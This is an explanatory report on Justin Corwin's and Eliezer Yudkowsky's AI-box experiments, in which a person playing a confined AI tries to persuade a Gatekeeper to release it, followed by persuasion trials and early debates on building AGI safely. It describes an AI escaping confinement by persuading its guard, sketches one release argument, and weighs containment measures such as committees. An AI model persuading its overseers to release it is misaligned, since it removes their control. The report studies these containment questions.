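# Justin Corwin: his AI-box experiments and his views on building AGI

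## Who was Justin Corwin, and what is the AI-box experiment?

Justin Corwin wrote on SL4, an early-2000s mailing list about superintelligent machines, and later worked at Adaptive A.I. Inc (a2i2), which Peter Voss founded in 2001 to develop and sell general intelligence software. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Justin Corwin* lists his job there as "programmer and AI psychologist". He was self-taught, with a particular interest in cognitive science, decision theory and educational psychology, and at a2i2 he dealt mainly with the cognitive side of the system's behaviour. He is best known for reporting 26 runs of the AI-box experiment, a text conversation in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who created SL4 and worked as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, devised the experiment in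 2002 and played it five times himself.

### SL4 and its vocabulary

SL4 is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky drew up to sort people by how much technological change they could contemplate calmly. The Foresight Institute, in its notice *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, told readers they had probably found their own level when the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured what people could accept calmly, not what they had heard of. Someone at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". Level four meant the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which minds smarter than humans take over progress and humans can no longer foresee its course. In theory, SL4's subscribers were no longer amazed by this and could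 start arguing about the details.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000. According to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky created the list "around 2001", but the earlier date is probably right because it rests on the list's own archive. SL4 seems to have grown out of Extropians, an older list that the Extropy Institute launched in the 1990s for people who hoped technology would lift the limits on human life. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Hal Finney and Wei Dai among the notable members. Dai also debated with Yudkowsky on SL4, where Rolf Nelson first posted his idea for deterring a hostile AI. The LessWrong Wiki says Yudkowsky often complained that the others could not reason in ways he found obvious, and that he went largely quiet on the list after trying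 and failing to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence).

This report uses four terms from these discussions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can learn and reason across many fields, unlike a chess program, which is limited to one. A seed AI is designed to improve its own design, so that each improved version can work on the next. A transhuman AI is more intelligent than any human. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI built so that its goals stay good for humans. He wrote a book-length work on the subject, *Creating Friendly AI*, which includes a glossary of more than forty pages.

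List members disagreed about how fast a seed AI would become a transhuman one. A late post, *simplistic models of capability growth* (Hines, 2009), is a good example of their more careful arguments. Hines asked people to specify which picture of growth they had in mind, and wrote out six of his own as equations. In the simplest, capability c rises in proportion to the effort e of human engineers, so dc/dt = k·e. In another, the system improves itself, so dc/dt = k·c and growth is exponential. In a more pessimistic version, each gain makes the next one harder, so dc/dt = k/c and capability grows only with the square root of time. Hines thought most talk about AGI assumed a mixture, in which engineers raise capability steadily until it crosses a threshold, after which self-improvement takes over and growth becomes exponential.

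In his last model, every cycle of the system's work passes through a part that the system can rewrite, which runs at speed m, and a part that it can't, which runs at speed n. The overall speed is 1/(1/n + 1/m). However much the system raises m by improving itself, its overall speed never exceeds n.

If the threshold model is right, a program that is manageable when programmers switch it on could become much cleverer than they are fairly soon afterwards. A natural precaution is to keep the program isolated until they know its goals.

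### The dispute about sealed hardware

Yudkowsky often met this proposal, and in July 2002 he set out the usual conversation in a message to the Extropians list, *AI-Box Experiments*. One person suggests building the AI in sealed hardware whose only link to the world is a single channel to its programmers, and keeping it there until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might hold an AI dumber than a human, but that a transhuman AI would talk its way out, because "Humans are not secure." The first person cannot see how anyone could be talked into opening the box against their will. The second answers that the AI would change what they want. The first insists that they can always say no, and the second stops arguing and offers a bet.

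The plan's weak point is the person who can open the box. Someone must have that power, because the people proposing the box wanted to let a Friendly AI out eventually, and that person has to decide largely on the basis of what the AI tells them. Yudkowsky claimed that physical and digital security cannot protect that person's judgement.

The experiment had a correspondingly narrow aim. Boxing's defenders said they could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI might say that would persuade them to let it out, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, wrote that the point was to show them they were wrong. If a human player could do it, a transhuman AI should find it easier. Another correspondent, Colin Hales, doubted that the situation would ever arise, since an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky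 mostly agreed, but he expected people to fall back on a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or on an AI trained in the open and confined afterwards. He thought a clear demonstration that humans cannot keep the AI in would rule out all these variants.

### How a run works

Two people meet in a private chat channel. One, the AI party, plays the confined AI, and the other, the Gatekeeper, decides whether to release it. They agree on a minimum length beforehand. In the protocol he published after his first two runs, Yudkowsky recommended at least two hours because typing is slow. The AI party wins if the Gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out. Otherwise, the AI party pays a small sum that Yudkowsky called the handicap.

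The AI party may say anything within the story, true or false, but almost everything outside it is forbidden. The imaginary AI can promise the Gatekeeper any reward, but the person playing it cannot offer a hundred dollars for a release, arrange for someone else to pay, or make threats. The AI party wins only if the Gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI go, so tricks do not count. A Gatekeeper who types "You are out" in answer to some other question has not released the AI, nor has one who accepts the blueprint of a nanotechnological factory, even though a real AI could obviously use it to escape.

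The Gatekeeper's one real duty is to keep talking until the minimum time is up. The Gatekeeper may not listen to music in another room or threaten to destroy the hardware the moment the AI asks for its freedom. But the Gatekeeper doesn't have to be reasonable, and may use bad logic, flatly refuse, or drop out of character.

Yudkowsky also had to stop the Gatekeeper from stalling with demands that can't be acted out in a chat. If the Gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI party can say it has provided one, and both then treat the cure as real. If the Gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI party skips the story ahead by a week. The AI party also decides the result of every test, including any inspection of the AI's source code, so the Gatekeeper cannot announce that the cure has killed the patients. The Gatekeeper can disregard all of this and still refuse to let the AI out. This is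 roughly the position the two would be in if the AI were real and knew far more than its guard.

A single Gatekeeper plays someone who is familiar with the AI project and has the full right to free the AI. The Gatekeeper may not consult friends or insist on a committee. These rules exclude some of the more sensible precautions a real laboratory might take, and Yudkowsky listed committees among the variants other people could try.

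One reader, Michael Wiik, called the whole idea ridiculous because the person playing the AI might lie, and the first lie could be the promise to follow the protocol. Yudkowsky answered that the Gatekeeper has the last word on what breaks the rules, and that the AI party wins only if the Gatekeeper writes to the list to say "I let the AI out". He added that an AI party who cheats would need the Gatekeeper's consent, and that getting it "shows something in itself".

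### Why the conversations stay secret

Afterwards the players disclose only the outcome, unless both agree to say more. When a correspondent asked to read the first two conversations, Yudkowsky refused. He argued that people who read a transcript would say they would not have fallen for that argument, and would still believe that a box could contain an AI. If they did not know what had happened to the Gatekeeper, they would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them. He also joked that he did not want anyone else to have "the human root password" (a root password gives complete control of a computer).

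His protocol also includes a more ordinary reason for secrecy. Neither player has to worry about being embarrassed if the AI party uses a dirty trick or the Gatekeeper is simply stubborn.

The first reason is a decent one, because people do overrate their own resistance once they have seen how a trick works. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what happened. They cannot tell whether the Gatekeeper heard a strong argument or a weak one, or whether the argument had anything to do with AI. They have to take the word of two people who have promised not to explain.

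### Yudkowsky's five runs

Nathan Russell, the first Gatekeeper, played in March 2002 with a handicap of $10 and released the AI. David McFadzean followed in July with a handicap of $20. He knew about Russell but did not think one release proved much, and he told Yudkowsky he could not imagine anything even a transhuman AI might say that would get him to open the box. He also released the AI, after what Yudkowsky put at around four hours. The rules allow the AI party to continue past two hours for as long as the Gatekeeper is willing to listen.

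Both runs took place before the protocol existed, and the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote that he had voluntarily kept to the AI party's rules both times, and that he wished he had thought to specify the Gatekeeper's rules in time.

Yudkowsky later did three more runs, which he did not add to his page. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay on attempting things that look impossible, describes them. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars, $5,000 in one example, if he could persuade them to let the AI out. He accepted three times, after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first run, lost the next two, and then stopped. "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose," he wrote. By later accounts, Carl Shulman was the Gatekeeper who let the AI out, and Russell Wallace and a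 player known as D. Alex were the ones who did not.

The AI was therefore released in three of the five runs, including both of the ten-dollar runs but only one of the three played for thousands. Russell and McFadzean gave up a small prize by releasing the AI, whereas the later Gatekeepers stood to lose thousands of dollars of their own money. The kind of player had also changed. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who actually favoured boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, but he thought the later challengers were mostly curious. With so few runs, nobody can separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the kind of player.

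Hal Finney raised a different doubt within days of the first announcement. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Finney (2002) was impressed but wondered how committed the Gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he asked what they thought would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in its box at all. He proposed that third parties question the Gatekeeper in public before the experiment and suggest reasons for holding out, so that everyone could see how strong the Gatekeeper's conviction was. Yudkowsky thought this was a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time.

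There is also a suspicion that the releases had little to do with the fiction. A commenter on *Shut up and do the impossible!* sketched how the AI party might argue for a release on real-world grounds. The AI party persuades the Gatekeeper that a dangerous self-improving AI is coming, and that it could talk its way out by means no human player has. Reporting that the AI stayed in the box would then give people false confidence and might help to get everyone killed, so the Gatekeeper ought to announce a release and keep the reason secret. The commenter admitted that this arguably breaks the ban on real-world stakes. Another reader replied that it would still show a Gatekeeper giving way, and a third that the experiment would be faked. I think the third reader has the stronger argument, because a Gatekeeper who opens the box to influence the public has not been moved by anything a confined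 AI could use.

Yudkowsky denied doing anything of the kind. He wrote in the same essay that he had used no clever trick and had not bribed the other player or otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment; he "just did it the hard way". One Gatekeeper, apparently Wallace, supported him in a web comment, saying that there were no unfair tricks and that both players had followed the spirit of the protocol as well as the letter. Ron Garret, who said he was playing the conspiracy theorist, asked how anyone could know that this was true, or even that the commenter was the person who had played. If the commenter was Wallace, he was describing a run that Yudkowsky lost, so his comment tells us little about how the three releases happened.

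In the protocol, Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that is better than none. It probably is for the narrow purpose he had in mind, since McFadzean had said he could not imagine being persuaded, and a few hours later he announced that he had let the AI out. But Yudkowsky played the AI in all five runs, so they don't show whether anyone else could do the same.

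## What did Corwin's 26 runs find, and what do they show?

Corwin reported his runs on SL4 in July 2002, in a post called *AI boxing*. According to a second-hand source, LessWrong's wiki entry *AI boxing containment*, Corwin played a superintelligence in 26 conversations, approached the Gatekeepers himself and set no time limit. He and Yudkowsky both talked people into releasing them "on many - but not all - occasions".

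That phrase covers both men, and the entry has no separate count for Corwin. Yudkowsky won only three times, so most of the "many" releases must be Corwin's, but the wording would fit eight releases or twenty. The entry also has nothing about who the Gatekeepers were, which of them refused, or what Corwin concluded.

If Corwin got the idea from Yudkowsky's first run, in March, he held all 26 conversations in about four months, and he may have held many of them before there were any written rules.

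### How his runs differed from Yudkowsky's

The biggest difference between Corwin's experiments and Yudkowsky's is that Corwin sought out his Gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's came to him. That let Corwin pick people he could beat, whether or not he meant to. It may also have given him a more ordinary sample, since people who volunteer to guard an imaginary AI for two hours are unusual. Without knowing where he found his Gatekeepers, we can't tell which effect was larger.

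Yudkowsky's experiments had a two-hour minimum, while Corwin's probably had no minimum. Corwin's Gatekeepers could presumably leave after ten minutes, which should have made it harder to persuade them to release the AI.

Yudkowsky's Gatekeepers also gave up money by releasing the AI. LessWrong mentions no stakes in Corwin's runs, and if there were none, his Gatekeepers lost nothing by agreeing. That wouldn't necessarily make the runs less realistic, because a bet gives the Gatekeeper a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the AI. Someone who thinks a release would be best for the imaginary world still wants the money. Without a bet, a Gatekeeper who takes the story seriously can decide on the merits, but one who doesn't has no reason to keep refusing.

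Yudkowsky's transcripts are secret, and LessWrong's entry gives no information on whether Corwin kept or published his. The game doesn't require secrecy. The AI Alignment Forum's list of experiments, which includes Corwin's 26 trials, also includes a log of a later run.

### How precise 26 runs could be

If the number of releases were available, the usual 95% margin of error for Corwin's success rate would be about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/26), where p is the share of runs he won and the runs are treated as independent. This is largest when p is one half, at about 19 percentage points. If he had won 13 of the 26 runs, for example, his underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 69%.

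Yudkowsky's five runs, with three releases, are too few for that formula. An exact calculation puts his success rate between about 15% and 95%, so he could be a player who usually loses or one who almost always wins. Corwin's count would therefore be much more informative.

But the margin covers only chance. It doesn't account for Corwin's choice of opponents, mistakes in his reporting, or Gatekeepers who were just playing along. It also assumes that every run had the same probability of success, which is doubtful because Corwin had had much more practice by the later runs. Even a perfect figure would describe only Corwin. The sample for judging whether persuasive people in general can talk their way out is two AI parties, however many conversations each held.

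### Why a second player mattered

Corwin's results still add to the evidence from Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky might simply have been unusually good at playing the AI. A poster called Arenamontanus made this point in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase. (Arenamontanus is probably the researcher Anders Sandberg, though only the pseudonym appears in the thread.) After Byzantine Laser brought up Yudkowsky's first two runs, Arenamontanus replied with a link to Corwin's report. Yudkowsky was hard to beat in a discussion "even when he is wrong", Arenamontanus wrote, so a success by somebody else strengthened the case that a persuasive AI of merely human level would be hard to keep locked up.

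The argument is fair, but Corwin was not a typical member of the public. He read the same mailing list as Yudkowsky, shared his interest in how minds work, and liked the game enough to play it 26 times.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy relied more heavily on Corwin in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper about how developers could safely test an AGI whose goals and abilities they don't yet know. They wrote that others had "replicated" Yudkowsky's result, and cited Corwin's post to the SL4 mailing list as one of two examples. "Replicated" is a generous word, because Corwin recruited his Gatekeepers differently and used different time rules, and the post is his own report. It would be more accurate to say that he reported a similar result from a looser version of the experiment.

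Babcock and colleagues used these runs to argue that developers should not let an untrusted AGI hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence, and should handle even its log files with great care once it passes a higher level. Their argument doesn't depend on Corwin's runs alone, since the paper also cites psychological research on how easily people can be manipulated. Limiting an AGI to a few multiple-choice answers would stop it from persuading people to release it, but would also make it far less useful and much harder to study.

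### Did the runs happen, and did the Gatekeepers mean it?

One poster in Byzantine Laser's thread, gambler1650, writing "as a scientist", doubted that the experiments were authentic. The poster suggested that the AI party and the Gatekeeper could be one person with two accounts, or two people who had agreed to pretend. The poster also said that nobody had published the results, and found it odd that no Gatekeeper had ever let anything slip. These comments were a response to Yudkowsky's page, but the doubt applies at least as well to Corwin's experiments, because Yudkowsky's page names his first two Gatekeepers, while LessWrong's entry names none of Corwin's.

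Arenamontanus answered that some of the people involved were acquaintances and very sincere, though they might be wrong or biased. Arenamontanus admitted that this only gave gambler1650 another stranger's credibility to judge, and agreed that somebody ought to do the experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. Corwin reported refusals as well as releases, which counts slightly in his favour, because someone inventing results to prove that boxes fail would have had less reason to include refusals.

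A more serious worry is that the runs happened but the Gatekeepers weren't trying very hard. Finney had raised the same worry about Yudkowsky's runs, though McFadzean had at least declared his conviction about boxing beforehand. Corwin approached his Gatekeepers, and some may have had no opinion about boxing until he asked them to play.

In the same Extropians list exchange as Finney, Anders Sandberg suggested running the experiment as a role-playing scenario. The setting could give the Gatekeeper a stronger motive to keep the AI in, and a committee or an audience could take part. He considered trying it on his own gaming group but worried that they would be too easy to persuade, since they had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky was interested in the results but asked him to label any such run as role-playing, because in a game "you want both sides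 to have a fair chance of winning".

This distinction matters a great deal for Corwin's runs. Someone who agrees to play a game with an acquaintance wants something to happen, and saying "no" all evening is dull. A Gatekeeper might open the box to make a better story, to be polite, or to get to bed. If Corwin's Gatekeepers had no money at stake, nothing counteracted these motives. The public questioning that Finney proposed would have helped more here than in Yudkowsky's runs.

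*About the AI box experiment*, a LessWrong post, contains a harsher version of the complaint. Its writer argued that a win shows only that the AI party can get someone to post a message announcing a release. A human player could do this by threatening the Gatekeeper's family or reputation, which a boxed AI has no power to harm. Yudkowsky's protocol forbids such threats, so the objection amounts to an accusation of cheating when applied to his runs. The writer's broader point doesn't depend on anyone having made a threat, however. A player risks almost nothing by announcing a release, while a person guarding a real AI would risk much more. The guard would also have more to gain, because a real AI could deliver the cures and riches that a human player can only describe.

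### Prisoners and committees

Arenamontanus said a colleague had offered real prisoners as a counterexample. Presumably many argue for their release, and very few get out that way. Arenamontanus thought this was because a prisoner has to persuade a system. Prisons punish disloyal jailers and check their decisions, so individually weak people can form a much stronger barrier together.

Byzantine Laser applied this to AI. A guard who wants to help a prisoner escape still has to get the prisoner past a guard at the front door who has no special sympathy for that prisoner. An AI laboratory could likewise give control of its computers' outside connections to people with little or no contact with the AI. Another poster, Decivre, noted that therapists talk to prisoners all the time without having the keys to their cells.

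Requiring three people to agree to a release makes it less likely that the AI gets out. If each has a one-in-ten chance of giving in, independently of the others, the AI gets out one time in a thousand. Even if each has a one-in-two chance, it gets out only one time in eight. In practice the three would not be independent, because they would hear similar arguments and the first to change sides could try to persuade the other two.

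Arenamontanus had further reservations. Badly organised groups can be very stupid, and an AI could get out without being deliberately released if someone ran its program on a connected computer or built something on its advice. Prisoners are also no cleverer, on average, than their guards, so their failure to get out is weak evidence about a transhuman AI. Prisons do support the view that no single person should both talk to the AI and be able to release it. Corwin's runs also suggest this, because each of his Gatekeepers had to decide alone.

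### Whether one release is enough

People who take the experiment seriously often reply that the success rate hardly matters, because if even one committed defender of boxing genuinely releases the AI, that disproves the claim that no argument could work. The risk also grows with repeated conversations. If an AI has a 1% chance of getting out in each conversation, its chance of getting out at least once in 100 independent conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

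A single release is enough to refute a claim as absolute as the one the defenders made, so the missing count matters less. A reader could dismiss most of Corwin's releases as politeness and still be left with one or two real ones. But the release has to come from somebody who was trying to refuse, and Yudkowsky's run with McFadzean is better evidence of that than anything in LessWrong's summary of Corwin's runs.

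The 63% figure rests on the stronger assumption that the conversations are independent, as if the AI met a different, randomly chosen guard each time. Suppose instead that one person in a hundred would give in at the first attempt and the other ninety-nine never would. A laboratory that used the same guard for all 100 conversations would face a total risk of 1%, which it could lower by screening its guards. But an AI that remembered its failures might improve, making each conversation riskier than the last.

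The 1% is also only an example. Estimating the danger to a real laboratory would require the failure rate for trained guards who had something to lose, and neither Corwin nor Yudkowsky tested any. The calculation is still a useful warning to anyone reassured by a low failure rate, because a guard who talks to an AI every working day has 100 conversations in about five months.

### Later players

Tuxedage (2013) later played the game too, and reported two wins as the AI party in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* In the same post, Tuxedage advises Gatekeepers that they should win by default and calls any exception "a statistical anomaly". This is hard to reconcile with the "many" releases that LessWrong attributes to Corwin and Yudkowsky. Corwin may have been exceptionally persuasive, but it seems more likely that his Gatekeepers were easier to persuade, since he chose them and perhaps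 offered them nothing for holding out.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* describes a loss from the Gatekeeper's side. The Gatekeeper lived with Ra, who played the AI, so they played in separate rooms and communicated only by text on Discord, a chat service. The Gatekeeper had barely prepared and, despite playing to win, let the AI out. They had not followed the custom of announcing the game on LessWrong beforehand, but the Gatekeeper had told a few friends and agreed with Ra to write about it afterwards.

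That custom exists because most people expect a refusal, and players who get one may not bother to tell anyone. If twenty pairs play and only the two whose games end in a release write about it, readers see two wins out of two. Corwin's series has an advantage here if he reported every run, because it includes his failures.

### Controlled trials of AI persuasion

Researchers have now compared AI systems with human persuaders in randomized, preregistered trials. These trials measure changes in opinions and donations, not whether people would let an AI out of the box. But they are relevant to Yudkowsky's assumption that if a human can achieve something in a text conversation, an AI can too.

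*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set, four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

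The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research each, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI beat them by 4.6 points. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders scored above the AI's average.

The researchers then coached the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and in messages of human length. This might give some encouragement to a laboratory that wanted to keep an AI in a box, since it could slow the AI's text channel in the same way. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters, and none of the systems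 in the trial was a transhuman AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted participants again later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Persuasion that fades could still get an AI out of its box, because the Gatekeeper has to agree only once.

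Unlike Gatekeepers, the participants had not promised to resist, and nobody had told them that changing their minds could be dangerous. Of those who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. That is a large difference, but it concerns ordinary political opinions. A closer test of boxing would recruit people who had publicly committed to keeping the AI in, pay them well for refusing, and publish every outcome.

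## What did Corwin think about building AGI and its risks?

Corwin's job was to help build an AGI, and in September 2005 he argued on SL4 that no lone genius could do it. The main dispute about risk at the time was between people who wanted a theory of safe AI before anybody built one and people who had already started building, including Corwin's employer, Peter Voss. Corwin's post is about how to organise the work and doesn't show where he stood in that dispute.

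It is unclear when Corwin joined a2i2. The Lifeboat Foundation dates the company to December 2001, seven months before he reported his AI-box experiments, so he may have run them before or after he joined. He signed his September 2005 post with the company's web address, so he had probably joined by then. That year a2i2 moved from research to practical implementation and began working towards a commercial product.

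### What a2i2 was building

A month after Corwin's AI-box report, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) described the prototype Voss's company was developing. Voss wrote it as a chapter for a forthcoming book, and wrote one part with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Voss told InTechnology, an Intel podcast, that he, Legg and another AGI developer, Ben Goertzel, came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" while choosing the book's title.

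Voss defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle. A system that knew almost nothing could still have it, as long as it could pick up knowledge and skills by itself and decide what was worth learning for its current goals. He accepted that this generality makes a system less capable at individual tasks. If IBM had also designed its chess computer Deep Blue to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases, he wrote, it would not have become chess champion.

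The prototype took in information through "probes", which were software sensors for images, sound and raw data from a keyboard, a database or the internet. The system aimed each probe and controlled how much detail it collected, because even a fairly simple environment contains far more detail than a program can use. Another probe monitored the system's internal state so that the system could adjust settings such as its learning rate.

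The system stored what it sensed as patterns. Each was a vector, or list of numbers describing features, with a tolerance for how far another pattern could differ and still match. The system merged new patterns with stored ones that were close enough, and deleted patterns that turned out not to matter. It also linked patterns that occurred together, in sequence or near each other in space, so that recognising one made the others easier to recognise. For example, if a door had usually opened just before a person appeared, seeing the door open would make a person easier to recognise.

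The prototype learned actions in much the same way, either from a teacher or by trying things at random, and feedback strengthened or weakened the links between situations and responses. It stored all of this in a single network that changed its own structure as it learned. Voss reported that the prototype could run on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory and process several complex patterns a second against more than a million stored features.

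He proposed three tests in simulated two-dimensional worlds:

- A security monitor would learn what a building normally looked like by watching it, learn minor disturbances from examples, and raise a full alarm at anything else.
- A "sight assistant" would move a virtual eye on spoken command and name at least a hundred objects.
- A maze explorer would learn to get around obstacles and harmful objects to reach hidden rewards.

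Voss conceded that other programs had done such things many times, but the achievement would be to do them all without task-specific programming. He gave no scores, so the chapter is better evidence of what a2i2 was attempting than of how well it worked.

### Why Voss thought this was a direct path

Most AI companies wrote a new program for each problem, whereas Voss wanted to solve the general problem of learning once and let the system learn the rest. He planned to start with roughly the intelligence of an animal. He argued that human thought needs only "modest structural improvements" on animal thought, since the genetic differences are small and evolution produced them quickly. He thought language, logic and abstract reasoning would be elaborations of the same pattern processing, and that working on them too early was "a costly sideshow".

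He was equally willing to do without robotics. Helen Keller was deaf and blind and Stephen Hawking was severely paralysed, so high intelligence can't require all the senses or full control of a body. He did not want to copy the brain either, because engineers had found building aeroplanes much easier than reverse-engineering birds.

Voss called the result a seed AI and divided its growth into two phases. In the first, programmers would code the basic skills that would let the system gather a lot of knowledge. In the second, the system would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately.

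He also gave an explanation for why so few people were trying this. He wrote that 80% of people in AI didn't believe in general intelligence. Of the rest, 80% didn't believe machines could reach the human level, at least not for a very long time. Of those who did, 80% worked on specialised projects for commercial or academic reasons, and 80% of the remainder had a poor conceptual framework. That leaves 0.2⁴ of the field, or about one researcher in 600. Voss called the figures a caricature with more than a grain of truth.

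The weakest step in Voss's argument is from animals to people. He himself called it controversial to claim that higher thought needs no new basic mechanism, and a prototype without language could not test the idea. The most versatile AI systems since then, large language models, take nearly the opposite approach. Developers train them on enormous collections of text using backpropagation, which adjusts a whole network to reduce its errors. Voss thought this method was poorly suited to learning bit by bit. He told InTechnology that these models won't become AGI because their core doesn't change as they receive new information. He said he might change his mind about this path if somebody found a way to train a model in bulk and then update it in real time.

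According to the Atlas Society's *Peter Voss*, Voss commercialised an earlier version of his technology as SmartAction. His present company, Aigo.ai, sells automated call-centre agents and has a separate AGI division. Voss and Jovanović (2023) still argued for "a more direct path" to AGI in *Concepts is All You Need*.

### Corwin's case against the lone genius

Corwin's 2005 argument began on a smaller mailing list, seedaiwannabees, where Michael Wilson had said he wouldn't be surprised if the first AGI was effectively the product of "one mad genius". Wilson thought AGI was very hard to understand, even harder to explain, and difficult to divide into parts that people could work on while knowing only how they connect to the others. He had tried to design an AGI with other people and found that it didn't work for anything nontrivial. The genius he had in mind would build on earlier research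 and might have a team of programmers, but they would follow the genius's instructions and design only the less central systems.

Corwin (2005), in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, brought the discussion to SL4 to get more people to take part. He wrote that he disagreed with Wilson, and "increasingly so" as he studied AI and other complex undertakings. He said the idea that one inventor can define the future was popular in America, and central among people who hoped to steer the world away from disaster by building AI themselves. But he knew of no evidence for it, and he couldn't think of anyone who deserved credit for both the innovative theory and the complex final design of a significant part of the modern world.

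His main example was Google, which he admitted he had chosen to favour his case. Although Google looked like a simple idea by two graduate students, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, other people had designed the cluster of computers it ran on, the file system that held its database, and MapReduce, a method of splitting a large job among many machines. The founders may have seen the need for these systems and even specified them, but the systems still shaped the company "in ways the founders did not plan or decide", by determining how many web pages it could store and how many kinds of request it could answer quickly.

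The Google example answers only part of Wilson's argument. Google could give its file system to one group and its search methods to another because the two connect in a fairly simple way, and Wilson argued that AGI can't be split up like this. Corwin accepted that AI is more integrated and more centrally planned than most software, but he didn't think the difference was large enough for one person to settle all the important details.

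His better argument was that even someone clever enough to solve every problem in AGI probably wouldn't, because people get stuck, run out of ideas or prefer to work on whatever interests them most. A person working alone is also prone to conceptual mistakes and "self induced theory blocks", by which Corwin seems to have meant getting trapped in one's own theories. Colleagues who merely carry out instructions don't help much with this. Corwin therefore wanted several people to do significant work on the core of the system, which Wilson reserved for the architect.

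He didn't think the project needed a division the size of Microsoft's or a research centre like Xerox PARC. But he thought it would need a culture to support it, and he left open whether a single company could contain such a culture. So far Corwin has been closer to right than Wilson, since teams of hundreds have built the leading language models, though he underestimated how large the organisations would become.

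Corwin did not discuss timelines, the speed of self-improvement, Friendly AI or confinement in the post. It would be a mistake to assume he shared Voss's opinions on them, since an employee can disagree with the founder. Corwin's 26 rounds of the AI-box experiment show that he was interested in confinement, but they don't show what he thought a company should do about it.

### Whether a theory of safety should come first

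Voss's 2002 chapter has no plan for making an AGI safe. He mentioned people who were "afraid of it" only when listing reasons why so few researchers were working on AGI. Some features he wanted would help anyone worried about safety, such as a design that engineers could understand and the ability to retrace the system's decisions. But he also wanted the AGI to have direct access to the internet and other machines, and he saw its ability to read its own design specifications as an advantage. These features would make it much harder to confine. The Lifeboat Foundation's list of his work includes a separate essay on the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI.

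Yudkowsky came to believe that the theory had to come first. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, realised what they would really have done, and decided that he was not ready to write code. By 2004 this was also the policy of his employer, the Singularity Institute. Its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), told donors that the theory of Friendly AI "must be sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin".

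Durant Schoon (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, took Yudkowsky's view to be that nobody should try to build a mind without a way to ensure that it can handle its own values competently. Schoon agreed, and named Voss and Goertzel as people who did not. He added that the disagreement might be about when to work on Friendly AI rather than whether to. The answer would depend on how cautious someone wanted to be and how seriously they took the possibility that a danger could arise too fast for humans to correct.

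Yudkowsky and Goertzel had already disagreed about the second of these considerations. In about October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote in *`friendly AI' research* that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI whose intelligence would grow slowly while it took part in a human economy. Yudkowsky expected much faster growth. He hoped to persuade Goertzel either that this was more likely or that it made sense to "overdesign" for it anyway.

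If growth is slow, there is a good case for building first. Programmers can watch a weak system make mistakes, and what they learn will probably be more useful than a theory about machines nobody has seen. A prototype still learning to navigate a maze in 2002 posed little immediate threat. But the case gets weaker as the system approaches Voss's second phase, when it starts to improve its own design. A company that waits until then to work on safety may have very little time, and will have a commercial reason to keep going.

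The people who wanted theory first disagreed about what the theory should contain. Schoon was replying to Bill Hibbard, who thought developers should give an AI simple initial values based on human happiness and let it elaborate them as it learned, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Hibbard wanted well-adjusted people to teach the AI under public monitoring. Schoon objected that an AI could follow such a value literally without understanding the reason for it, and might fill the world with tiny machines that drugged everyone into bliss. He wanted an AI that understood why its values were good, so it could reconstruct them if they were damaged and preserve them when it redesigned itself.

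Schoon admitted that this would be difficult. It depends on building an AI that can understand humans, itself and the origin of values, and nobody in 2003 knew how to do that. People might therefore have had to build fairly capable systems before they could learn some of what the theory required.

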